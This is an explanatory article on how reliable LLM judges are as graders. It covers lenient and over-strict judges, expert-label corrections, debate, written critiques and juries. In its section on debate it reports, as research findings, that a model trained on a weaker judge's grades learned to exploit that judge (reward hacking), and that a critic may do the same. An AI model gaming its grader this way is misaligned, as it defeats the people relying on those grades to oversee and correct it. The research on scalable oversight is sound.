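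Pass rates alone cannot determine how accurate the candidates are. Candidates that are right 60% and 90% of the time get the same pass rates from the lenient judge above as candidates that are right 87.6% and 93.9% of the time get from a perfect judge. Without any human labels, the method's largest error was 15.8 points, worse than assuming that everything was correct. Labels for one candidate's comments show how often each judge is wrong, which was enough for the method to match the veto. With five labelled candidates, the error on the sixth was 1.2 points.

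| Method | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, before repairs | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairs | 4.8 |
| Minority veto, after repairs | 2.8 |
| Correction with five labelled candidates | 1.2 |

The last figure is an average over six trials, each with a different candidate held out, while the others are the worst result for any candidate. The correction still seems better than the veto, because with four or more labelled candidates even its worst trial had a smaller error than the best vote. But this was an easy test, because the six candidates were so alike. Guessing, without the judges, that the sixth was as good as the average of the other five would have been wrong by only 2.3 points on average.

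The correction also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every candidate, which appears to be untrue in this study. At the veto's average error rates, GPT-4's score would have been 5.4 points too high, but the largest error for any candidate was 2.8 points. The judges were apparently harder on GPT-4's comments than on the others'. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case in which a correction shared between two candidates put one 33 points behind the other on biology questions when it was really 5 points ahead.

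### Newer judges and more specific questions

The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, but newer judges can be just as lenient. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (November 2026) tested three judges on explanations of why a request had been denied. Asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the judges gave 84 to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings were barely better than chance at separating explanations that would help the person from those that would not.

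The three judges also answered a more specific question, rating whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts that the explanation named. This worked far better for two of them. Given one explanation that would work and one that would not, GPT-6 Luna would rate the working one higher about 97% of the time, and Gemma-4-31B about 92%. Qwen3.8-27B would do so only 67% of the time, so the more specific question did not make up for a weaker judge.

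### When false alarms dominate

MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, had the opposite problem. Most of the failures its judges flagged were false alarms, according to *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026). The company runs 21 judges, each with a rubric for one kind of failure, such as ignoring a student in distress, praising work too much or stopping mid-sentence. When a judge fails a response, the flag can go to an analyst, who decides whether the product needs to change.

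In six months, the judges marked 140,000 of 2.5 million evaluations as failures, and a second model did not confirm 94% of those failures. The judges could still have been right, because a lenient second model would also dismiss real failures. A benchmark of 2,482 artificial cases, designed to resemble difficult requests from teachers and students, gives stronger evidence that the judges were wrong. A check by people and fixed rules found that only 24 of the 4,002 flags the judges raised on it (0.6%) were correct.

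This is largely because real faults are rare. The table shows what happens if the lenient judge from the earlier calculation grades 100,000 outputs.

| Faulty outputs | Faults flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 1,875 | 3,700 | 34% |
| 100 | 25 | 3,996 | 0.6% |

The judge is equally lenient in both rows and wrongly flags 4% of the correct outputs in each. When only one output in a thousand is faulty, those false alarms far outnumber the faults it catches. Even a judge that caught every fault and wrongly flagged only 1% of correct outputs would raise about ten false alarms for every real fault.

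This also makes it hard to show that a judge is good enough. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that checked every step of an AI agent's work raised no false alarms on 100 faultless runs. With so few runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of its flags would be correct.

Besides the problem of rarity, MagicSchool had some judges that were far too strict. Two of the 21, one checking for shallow answers and the other for AI-style writing, produced 61% of the flags on the benchmark. The shallow-answer judge flagged more than half of all the cases.

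### How MagicSchool reduced false alarms

Rohlfs and colleagues made three changes. They chose the best model for each judge, ran most judges several times on each response, and flagged a response only if it failed every run. A single pass therefore clears a response, whereas a few objections are enough to reject one under the minority veto. Each rule counters the more troublesome error in its setting. MagicSchool's rule also takes little compute, because the system stops at the first pass and most responses need only one run.

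Third, the team softened the rubrics so that only clear, serious failures counted. The old rubric for excessive praise could fail a response for three complimentary phrases close together, even if the response also gave the student specific corrections. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must be obviously excessive on a first reading and displace educational content. The team's records suggest that the rubric changes made the most difference. In an early test on three judges, running each judge three times reduced flags by only about 40%.

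After the changes, the judges raised 88 flags on the same benchmark and 43 were correct, so precision rose from 0.6% to 49%. The number of correct flags also rose, from 24 to 43, which shows that the improvement did not come only from raising fewer flags. The size of the improvement is less certain because people checked all 88 later flags by hand, unlike the earlier ones, and the team had tuned the judges on this benchmark. None of the cases came from live use.

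Less sensitive judges may miss real failures, so the team also wrote 570 examples of severe ones. The new judges caught all of them, while one of the old judges had caught only 73% of its examples. But the new examples were deliberately obvious, and the team did not measure how many ordinary faults the judges miss. Requiring all of a judge's runs to flag a fault could make such misses common. If a judge flags a subtle fault 80% of the time and its runs are independent, five runs will all flag it only 33% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this risk for a system that guides product changes, but say the rule would be unsuitable for moderating live conversations.

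Measuring the misses in live use would take a lot of reading. The team once included randomly sampled real conversations in its tests but stopped, partly because the conversations contained too few failures to be useful. If one response in a thousand is faulty, analysts would have to read about 50,000 responses to find 50 faults.

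## How many expert labels a weak judge can replace

Because expert labels cost more than a judge's verdicts, developers often have experts label a small sample of the candidate's outputs and have the judge grade a much larger one. The judge also grades the small sample, so the developer can compare the judge's pass rate with the experts' and correct for the difference.

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved that a judge that is wrong at least as often as the candidate can save at most half the expert labels, however many outputs it grades.

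### Why the judge's scores need correcting

A weak judge can rank candidates in exactly the wrong order. Suppose it grades yes/no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and every candidate correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some others. A candidate then agrees with the judge on every question the judge gets right, and on every question both get wrong, since a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. They disagree only where the candidate is right and the judge is wrong, so each extra correct answer lowers the candidate's score by one mark.

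Real models don't fit this pattern perfectly, but the problem still appears. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to grade the ten leading models of July 2024 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Llama's answers were 79% correct, yet they ranked the models badly out of order. A simulated judge that gave the right answer only 60% of the time, and otherwise picked a wrong one at random, ranked the same models almost perfectly. A real judge's errors can affect some models more than others, while random errors affect them all in much the same way.

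A judge with a high agreement rate can still rank two candidates in the wrong order. If it agrees with the experts 90% of the time, the pass rate it gives a candidate could be up to 10 points too high or too low. Without further assumptions, a developer could trust its ranking of two candidates only if they were more than 20 points apart. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and reliably ranking two that are 2 points apart would require an agreement rate above 99%.

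### The corrected estimate

The correction is simple:

corrected pass rate = judge's pass rate on the large sample + (experts' pass rate on the small sample − judge's pass rate on the small sample)

Suppose the judge accepts 92% of 10,000 outputs. On a separate sample of 100, the judge accepts 91 and the experts accept 88. The judge's pass rate on the small sample is three points higher than the experts', so the corrected pass rate for the 10,000 outputs is 89%.

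This estimate is unbiased if both samples are drawn at random from the same pool of outputs, meaning that its average over many repetitions would equal the experts' true pass rate. The judge's pass rate is then the same in both samples on average, so the two judge terms cancel and leave only the experts' pass rate. This works however bad the judge is, and the developer doesn't need to know what kind of mistakes it makes. But the small sample has to come from the candidate under test, because the judge may grade another candidate more leniently. The method also treats the experts' labels as correct, although experts make mistakes too.

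Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. It measures the judge's net bias directly, whereas Lee and colleagues recommend estimating the judge's true positive and true negative rates separately, then using them to run the pass-rate formula backwards.

### What the judge adds to 100 expert labels

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one sample, so the value of the judge depends on how much it reduces this random error. Suppose a candidate is right 90% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of its correct outputs and 50% of its faulty ones. On average, 1,000 outputs would divide like this:

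| | Correct outputs | Faulty outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 855 | 50 |
| Judge rejects | 45 | 50 |

The judge is right about 905 outputs (90.5%), but nearly half of the outputs it rejects are correct.

With this judge, the simple correction does more harm than good. Even with unlimited judge scores, 100 expert labels would give an estimate only as precise as 95 expert labels would give without the judge. The solution is to give the judge less weight:

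estimate = experts' pass rate on the small sample + w × (judge's pass rate on the large sample − judge's pass rate on the small sample)

Setting w to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The term in brackets adjusts for chance in how the small sample was drawn. If the judge accepts more of the small sample than of the large one, the small sample probably contains more good outputs than usual, so the estimate should come down.

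How far the weight should come down depends on how much more often the outputs the judge accepts are correct than those it rejects. In the example, 94.5% of the outputs the judge accepts are correct, compared with 47.4% of those it rejects. With a very large number of judge scores, the best weight is the difference between these two shares, about 0.47. If the developer knows the best weight, adding the judge never makes the estimate less precise.

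The saving then depends on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. With unlimited judge scores, each expert label is worth

1 / (1 − squared correlation)

labels used without a judge. When every verdict is pass or fail,

squared correlation = b(1 − b)(TPR + TNR − 1)² / (a(1 − a))

where b is the share of outputs that are correct and a is the share the judge accepts. In the example, b is 0.9, a is 0.905, and TPR + TNR − 1 is 0.45. The squared correlation is about 0.21, so 100 expert labels are worth about 127. The typical error of the estimate falls from 3.0 percentage points to 2.7.

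Grading more outputs with the judge soon stops helping. With 1,000 extra judge scores, the 100 expert labels give an estimate as precise as 124 expert labels would alone. The judge's verdicts account for about 21% of the variation in the experts' labels, and extra judge scores can remove only that part of the random error. Reducing the rest requires more expert labels.

The squared correlation would have to be 0.9 for 100 expert labels to be worth 1,000. The lenient judges in the study of feedback on student programs are far below this. If 92.5% of outputs are correct, a judge that accepts 96% of the correct ones and rejects 25% of the faulty ones makes 100 expert labels worth only 106.

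A judge can have the right pass rate and still save no expert labels. If it ignored the outputs in the example and accepted 90% of them at random, it would match the candidate's true score on average and agree with the experts 82% of the time. But the developer could not tell from its verdicts which outputs were correct. Nor could the developer know in advance that the judge's pass rate was right, and checking it would take as many expert labels as grading the candidate without the judge.

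Dorner and colleagues showed that no other unbiased method gets around this limit when the verdicts are pass/fail. Their proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general result about how precise an unbiased estimate can be. They assumed that the developer samples outputs at random and doesn't model how the judge's errors depend on the question.

### When the judge is worse than the candidate

The doubling limit applies when the judge's agreement rate with the experts is at least 50% and no higher than the candidate's share of correct outputs. When the judge grades yes/no questions by answering them itself, its agreement rate equals its own accuracy, so the upper bound means that the judge is no better at the questions than the candidate.

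On other tasks, the condition does not depend directly on which model is more capable. A judge that accepted every output would have an agreement rate equal to the candidate's share of correct outputs. The limit therefore covers any judge that is right at least half the time but does no better than accepting everything. It does not cover a judge that is usually wrong, because the developer could learn a lot by reversing its verdicts.

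To prove the limit, Dorner and colleagues hold the candidate's score and the judge's agreement rate fixed and vary the split of the judge's mistakes between accepting faulty outputs and rejecting correct ones. The squared correlation is always highest at one of the two extremes of that split.

If the judge accepts every faulty output, the squared correlation cannot exceed 1/9, so 100 expert labels combined with the judge's grades are worth at most 112.5 expert labels alone. The weak judge in the yes/no example does this because it shares every mistake the candidates make. This is a pure case of the capability gap, since the judge cannot recognise any of the candidates' errors.

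If the judge rejects every faulty output instead, its only mistakes are rejections of correct ones. Under the theorem's condition, it must reject at least as many correct outputs as faulty ones, so at least half of its rejections are wrong. In the best case exactly half are wrong, and the squared correlation is 1 − 1/(2b). Each expert label used with the judge is then worth 2b expert labels used alone. For a candidate that is right 90% of the time, 100 labels are worth 180. The figure approaches 200 as the candidate's accuracy approaches 100%.

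The judge in the worked example narrowly fails to meet the condition, because it is right 90.5% of the time and the candidate 90%. A more general version of the theorem covers such cases. If the judge makes a fraction f as many mistakes as the candidate, each expert label is worth at most 2/f labels. Here f is 0.95, so the limit is about 2.1, well above the actual value of 1.27.

A judge can save many more expert labels if judging is far easier than the candidate's task, for example because the judge has a reference answer. If the judge accepted 99% of the correct outputs in the example and rejected 99% of the faulty ones, 100 expert labels would be worth about 970. The theorem also applies to human judges. If crowdworkers' majority verdicts are wrong more often than the candidate is, their labels are worth little compared with the experts'.

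### Savings on MMLU and MT-Bench

Dorner and colleagues measured the correlation for real judges and calculated the largest saving in expert labels it would allow with unlimited judge scores. On MMLU, the judges were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Each judge answered the questions itself and passed a model's answer if it matched its own. With the judge's scores added, each expert label was worth less than two labels used without a judge, often much less, except when strong judges graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Its worth stayed below two even when GPT-4 graded Llama 3 70B, which is weaker than GPT-4.

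MT-Bench tests how well chatbots follow instructions. Experts compared responses from pairs of models, and the researchers measured how well GPT-4's preferences matched the experts' majority verdicts. The value of a label came close to two for some of the six candidates but did not reach two for any of them. The researchers excluded ties, which may have made the judge look better, since ties are probably the hardest cases.

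Letting the judge express uncertainty raised the value of the expert labels for every candidate. The judge, Llama 3.1 405B, gave a probability for each possible MMLU answer, and the researchers used the probability of the candidate's answer as the score. The value rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B but stayed below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

A judge that is weaker overall might still be stronger in some subjects, so the researchers also looked at MMLU's 57 subjects separately. The value of a label stayed below two in every subject when GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude and Llama 3.1 405B, but exceeded two in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4.

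All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the measured savings may not apply to newer ones. The theorem doesn't depend on which models a developer uses, but the developer has to measure the correlation again for each new judge and candidate.

### Putting limits on the judge's error rates

The doubling limit assumes that the estimate is unbiased and that the developer learns about the judge's mistakes only from the expert sample. The method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* can do better by relaxing these assumptions. It searches for the candidate's failure rate and the judge's error rates that best fit all the labels, but considers only error rates within set ranges. If the range for the true positive rate is 93% to 97%, for example, the search excludes the possibility that the judge accepts only 85% of correct outputs.

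The table shows how much perfect knowledge of the error rates would help in the earlier example. It gives the value of 100 expert labels, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Extra outputs graded by the judge | Error rates unknown | Error rates known exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 112 | 121 |
| 1,000 | 124 | 312 |
| 10,000 | 127 | 2,220 |

This improvement depends on the developer already knowing the judge's error rates. The developer can then estimate the true pass rate from the judge's pass rate. Every extra judge score makes that estimate more precise, so there is no fixed limit on how many expert labels the judge can replace.

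In practice, nobody knows the rates exactly, and small errors in them matter. With 10,000 judge scores, assuming that the judge accepts 96% of correct outputs when it really accepts 95% would make the estimate about two points too low, which is still better than the typical error of 2.7 points without the assumption. But if the assumed rate is two points too high, the estimate is nearly four points too low, which is worse than making no assumption. More judge scores do not remove this bias. When failures are rare, the true positive rate is the more important of the two rates to get right, because most outputs are correct.

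Measuring the true positive rate precisely enough takes many expert labels. In the example, a sample of 100 outputs would contain about 90 correct ones, and the measured rate would typically be off by 2.3 points. Reducing the error to one point would take about 530 labels. A developer could reuse rates measured on an older candidate, but judges often miss more of a stronger candidate's errors. If the true negative rate fell from 50% to 30%, a developer using only the old rate and the judge's scores would conclude that the new candidate was right 94.4% of the time, when the true figure was 90%.

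In their experiments, the researchers estimated a plausible range for each error rate from the same expert labels they used to grade the candidate, rather than assuming outside knowledge. These ranges add no new information, but they make the estimate less sensitive to chance in return for a small bias. The researchers acknowledge that their theory does not cover this double use of the labels.

The gains were correspondingly modest. The method reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and random error, by up to about 9%, roughly as much as 10% more expert labels would. A second version grouped outputs by the judge's confidence and estimated the error rates separately for each group. It reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, equivalent to about 43% more labels. The gains were largest when there were few expert labels, and the second version could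 do worse than the alternatives when the limits were too wide.

These results provide little evidence about weak judges, because the judges in the main tests on real data were much larger than the models they judged. Llama 3.1 8B checked a toxic-comment classifier built on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and Llama 3.3 70B checked the safety of responses by the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca.

### Google's guidance on auditing judges

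In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing a judge before relying on it. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), the guidance recommends checking whether the judge gives the same output the same score each time, comparing its verdicts with those of human experts, and using more than one judge.

Large differences between repeated scores suggest that the rubric is too ambiguous. But a judge can be consistent without being accurate, since one that accepted everything would give the same score every time.

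Google recommends measures that correct for chance when comparing a judge with experts, because raw agreement can make a lenient judge look better than it is. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers and found that raw agreement on MT-Bench was 33 to 41 points higher than agreement corrected for chance.

One such measure is Cohen's kappa, the unweighted form of the kappa that Ospanov and colleagues used for olympiad proofs. The judge in the worked example agrees with the experts 90.5% of the time, but chance alone would produce 82.4% agreement, so its kappa is only 0.46. That is well below the minimum of 0.61 that a separate Google guide, Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, recommends for agreement among human experts.

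Kappa also roughly indicates how many expert labels a judge can save. When the judge and the experts accept about the same share of outputs, kappa nearly equals the correlation between their verdicts. A judge with a kappa of 0.61 would therefore make 100 expert labels as informative as about 159 without the judge.

Google suggests two ways to use several judges. In the first, each judge grades a single criterion, such as accuracy or tone, so that polished writing is less likely to raise the accuracy score. In the second, at least two different models grade the same output, and a team can treat disagreement between them as a warning that the grading has deteriorated, without immediate human review. The second method misses errors when the judges make the same mistake, as all 14 judges of the feedback on student programs sometimes did.

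## Giving a weaker judge help: debate, critiques and juries

Expert labels can correct a weak judge's average score but don't change its individual verdicts. To improve those verdicts, a developer can have two strong models debate in front of the judge, show the judge a written critique of the output, or combine the verdicts of several judges.

### Debate before a weak judge

In a debate, two equally capable models defend opposing answers and a weaker judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 to help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The idea is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so the debater with the right answer should have an advantage. For example, if a judge had to grade the summary of the novel about Ruth without a copy of the book, a debater who had the book could quote the conversation about the wet boots.

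Early experiments mostly used a single reading task. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine collections of questions, each question with one right and one wrong answer. In three collections, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. They could quote from it, and a tool confirmed that the quotations were genuine. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and college-level questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

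When the judges lacked the article, debate made all of them except Gemma 7B more accurate than they were answering alone. But all four did best when they read the article themselves, so a developer who can give the judge the source should try that first.

Debate helped much less when the judge lacked ability but not information. On the text questions without an article, GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone, while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant gain. Gemma 7B did worse with debate, probably because it was too weak to learn much from the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging debates between copies of itself, also did worse than it did alone.

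Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. Debate gave better results, but consultancy was easy to beat because the researchers made the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time. In a more realistic version, the adviser chose its own side, and the judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. Judges were much better at spotting a strong model's wrong choice when an opponent argued against it, though slightly worse at accepting its right ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

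Later experiments have not shown debate to be dependable for AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before they read a debate to 57.6% afterwards, while people who questioned a single adviser did not improve. The starting figure was low partly because about half the participants began with a false belief about the subject, and the final figure is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

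The results for AI judges depended on the model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. People and models may have differed because the debaters told people facts they had never heard, whereas the larger models already knew most of the answers.

Carro and colleagues also instructed some judges to start from a true or a false belief about the subject. Debate strengthened whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 started with. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, but even after the debates it overcame the false belief only 20.2% of the time.

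A judge that cannot follow a debate may do better if the two models try to settle their disagreement. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. After a standard debate, the judges were right 49.2% of the time, no better than guessing. In a second method, the models instead looked for the specific point that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. The judges then saw an agreed answer or a narrower dispute, and were right 62.1% of the time.

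This improvement doesn't require the judge to understand more. Once the models agree, the judge will usually accept their answer, so its accuracy depends mainly on them. If they agree on a wrong answer, the judge is unlikely to notice. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models follow their instructions and reason reliably, but a developer grading a new model may not be able to assume this.

Debate may be more useful for training a model than for grading one. A model trained on a judge's grades can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class trained on mathematics problems with grades from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model quickly learned to exploit the judge when it graded without help, but the judge remained accurate throughout training when a critic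 argued against the answers. According to the paper, the critic may also learn to exploit the judge unless the training limits what the critic can do.

### Written critiques

A critique is simpler than a debate, because one model lists the faults it finds in an output and the judge decides whether they are real. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested this with human reviewers in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to comment on faults in computer code.

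To get code with known faults, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written. They also asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. A second set contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, which were more natural but usually easier to spot, since a human reviewer had already caught them.

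Contractors with a median of five years' Python programming experience then reviewed programs without help, typically spending 50 minutes on each. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. Other contractors compared the reviews without knowing who had written them, and preferred the model's to the human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 63% of the time for natural ones. The human reviewers could run the code and consult manuals, so they mostly faced a capability gap. The researchers think the human reviewers missed bugs because they wrote shorter reviews, did not know some of the software libraries, and found some of the bugs very hard.

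CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. A critic that makes more claims will catch more real faults but also report more false ones. Contractors who started with CriticGPT's comments and could edit or delete them wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and they included fewer nonexistent or trivial faults than CriticGPT did by itself.

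In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT training answers that a reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer gave answers rated "flawless" a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. This difference does not measure how much the critiques improved people's judgement, because CriticGPT also selected the answers they reviewed.

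An AI judge may check a critic's claims less carefully than a human reviewer would. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems or grid puzzles and defend its solution. Another copy of the model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution. The weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, so its only disadvantage was being less capable. The study compared this judge with one that saw the solution and the defence but no critic's argument.

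The table shows how much the critic raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. It also shows how often the judge worked through the problem for itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Strong model and judge | Change in macro-F1, in points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
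| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where the critic helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge still checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to show which of these conditions mattered more. The size of the gain also depended on the instructions, and with a simpler prompt the first pairing gained only 7.3 points.

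Where the critic helped, the share of incorrect solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct ones about as often as before. Critiques can therefore reduce leniency, the most common fault of the judges described earlier. The critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second adviser used a similar amount of computation but did not produce the same gain.

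A critique can therefore narrow a capability gap, but the developer needs some outputs with known verdicts to check whether the critic is better than the judge. A critic with access to a source the judge lacks could also narrow an information gap by quoting that source, as Kenton and colleagues' debaters did.

### Juries and shared errors

A jury is a group of judges that grade the same output. The developer combines their verdicts, usually by majority vote or by averaging their scores. The case for juries goes back to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is right 78% of the time. With nine judges, that rises to 90%. Independence means that when one judge gets an output wrong, the others are no more likely to get it wrong. If all nine judges make the same mistakes, the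 jury is right only 70% of the time.

Majority voting also increases errors if each judge is wrong more often than right, as lenient judges are on faulty outputs. If three independent judges each reject 25% of the faulty outputs, a majority vote rejects only 16%. The minority veto used on feedback for student programs avoids this by rejecting an output when a few judges object, even if most approve.

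Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent nine judges from seven model families were. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The number of independent votes that a jury is worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

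where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Here r was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with equally correlated errors could never raise this above 1/r, or about 2.6.

The nine-judge jury was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best member (71.8%). Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, but even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the jury was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Choosing judges from different companies did not prevent shared errors, since each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors combined judges from two different companies.

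Combining votes also adds little accuracy when the judges are small models. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a single vote from the small model Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time, and a majority of five votes was right 48.2% of the time. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

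Even a grader with a very different design can share a jury's errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer to a rubric question but writes no explanation. They collected 84 of its most confident errors, 12 from each of seven sets of human-rated texts, including essays, chatbot replies and dialogues. Three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judged the same texts. Their individual verdicts matched Jev's wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. A jury taking the median of the three verdicts gave Jev's wrong answer in 82 of the 84 cases. For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the jury repeated 73 of 84 confident errors.

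Some of these errors may be matters of opinion. Of the 72 Jev errors on texts with several human raters, the raters had disagreed about 62. But such disagreement can't explain the results on HealthBench, a medical test for which doctors wrote the rubrics. The doctors were unanimous on 11 of the 12 confident Jev errors that the researchers examined there, yet the three language models gave Jev's answer in 32 of their 36 verdicts. The jury was not significantly more accurate than the best single judge on any of the study's nine sets of texts, and on essays by language learners it was 12.8 percentage points less accurate.

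A jury can still help if its members have different weaknesses. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (2025), Li, Wu and colleagues tested a strong jury and a weak one on news summaries that developers of summarisation systems had rated from 1 to 5. They counted ratings of 1 to 3 as poor. The strong jury was GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Claude Sonnet, and the weak jury was GPT-3.5, Prometheus 2 and Mixtral 8x7B. Each jury averaged its members' scores. The table gives F1 scores for finding poor summaries, where higher is better.

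| Quality judged | Best strong judge | Strong jury | Best weak judge | Weak jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Faithfulness | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Fluency | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Relevance | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The strong jury beat its best member on all four qualities, though by only 0.02 or 0.03. Its members had different biases, and averaging their scores reduced the effect of each. GPT-4 was too hard on short summaries and Llama on long ones, while Claude marked down some faithful summaries because they had no central theme. The weak jury gained almost nothing over its best member, and it did worse on three of the four qualities when the researchers also counted how well it recognised good summaries. All these judges are now old, and most were probably more capable than the systems that wrote the summaries, so the strong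 jury's success provides little evidence about judging a stronger candidate.

A jury can average out its members' quirks, but it doesn't by itself close a capability gap or an information gap, because all its members may lack the same ability or facts. Letting the judges discuss their verdicts can spread mistakes as well as correct them. When Carro and colleagues had juries of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate until they agreed, the juries' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In three-judge juries of this model, an outnumbered judge gave up its answer 25.8% of the time when it was right and 17.7% of the time when it was wrong. Discussion was more useful when the judges were different models, and the accuracy of juries of seven such judges rose from 58.3% to 64.3%.

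Errors seem to be more independent among people than among AI judges. Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters, about twice the figure for the nine AI judges, although the estimate treats the people as interchangeable. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, combining people's votes after a debate, with more weight given to confident votes, produced an accuracy of 65.3%, up from 45.8% before the debate. Requiring people to discuss their answers first did not measurably improve accuracy.

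## Writers judging summaries of their own stories

A short story has no answer key of the kind a mathematics problem can have. Much of what happens may only be implied, and two attentive readers can finish the story with different ideas of who did what. The source author, who wrote the text that the candidate summarised, can say what the story was supposed to mean.

Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues at Columbia University (2024), in *Reading Subtext*, had nine writers grade AI summaries of their own unpublished stories, then put the same questions to two language models. They collected the summaries between December 2023 and January 2024, so the scores are out of date as a measure of what models can do. The experiment is still useful as a direct comparison between AI judges and the stories' writers.

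### Nine writers and 25 stories

The researchers recruited writers through the mailing lists of creative-writing degree programmes, posts on X and direct emails, and screened them by education or portfolio. Eight of the nine writers had a writing degree and seven had published some of their work. Each could submit up to five stories that had never appeared online. Four writers sent five stories each and the other five sent one each, so four people wrote 20 of the 25 stories and judged the summaries of them.

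The writers received $50 for each story and its evaluation. Seven also did the slower, optional task of marking individual errors in the summaries, which cost another $1,150. In all, the writers' stories and grading cost $2,400. All the GPT-4 use in the experiment, including writing and judging summaries, cost $58.

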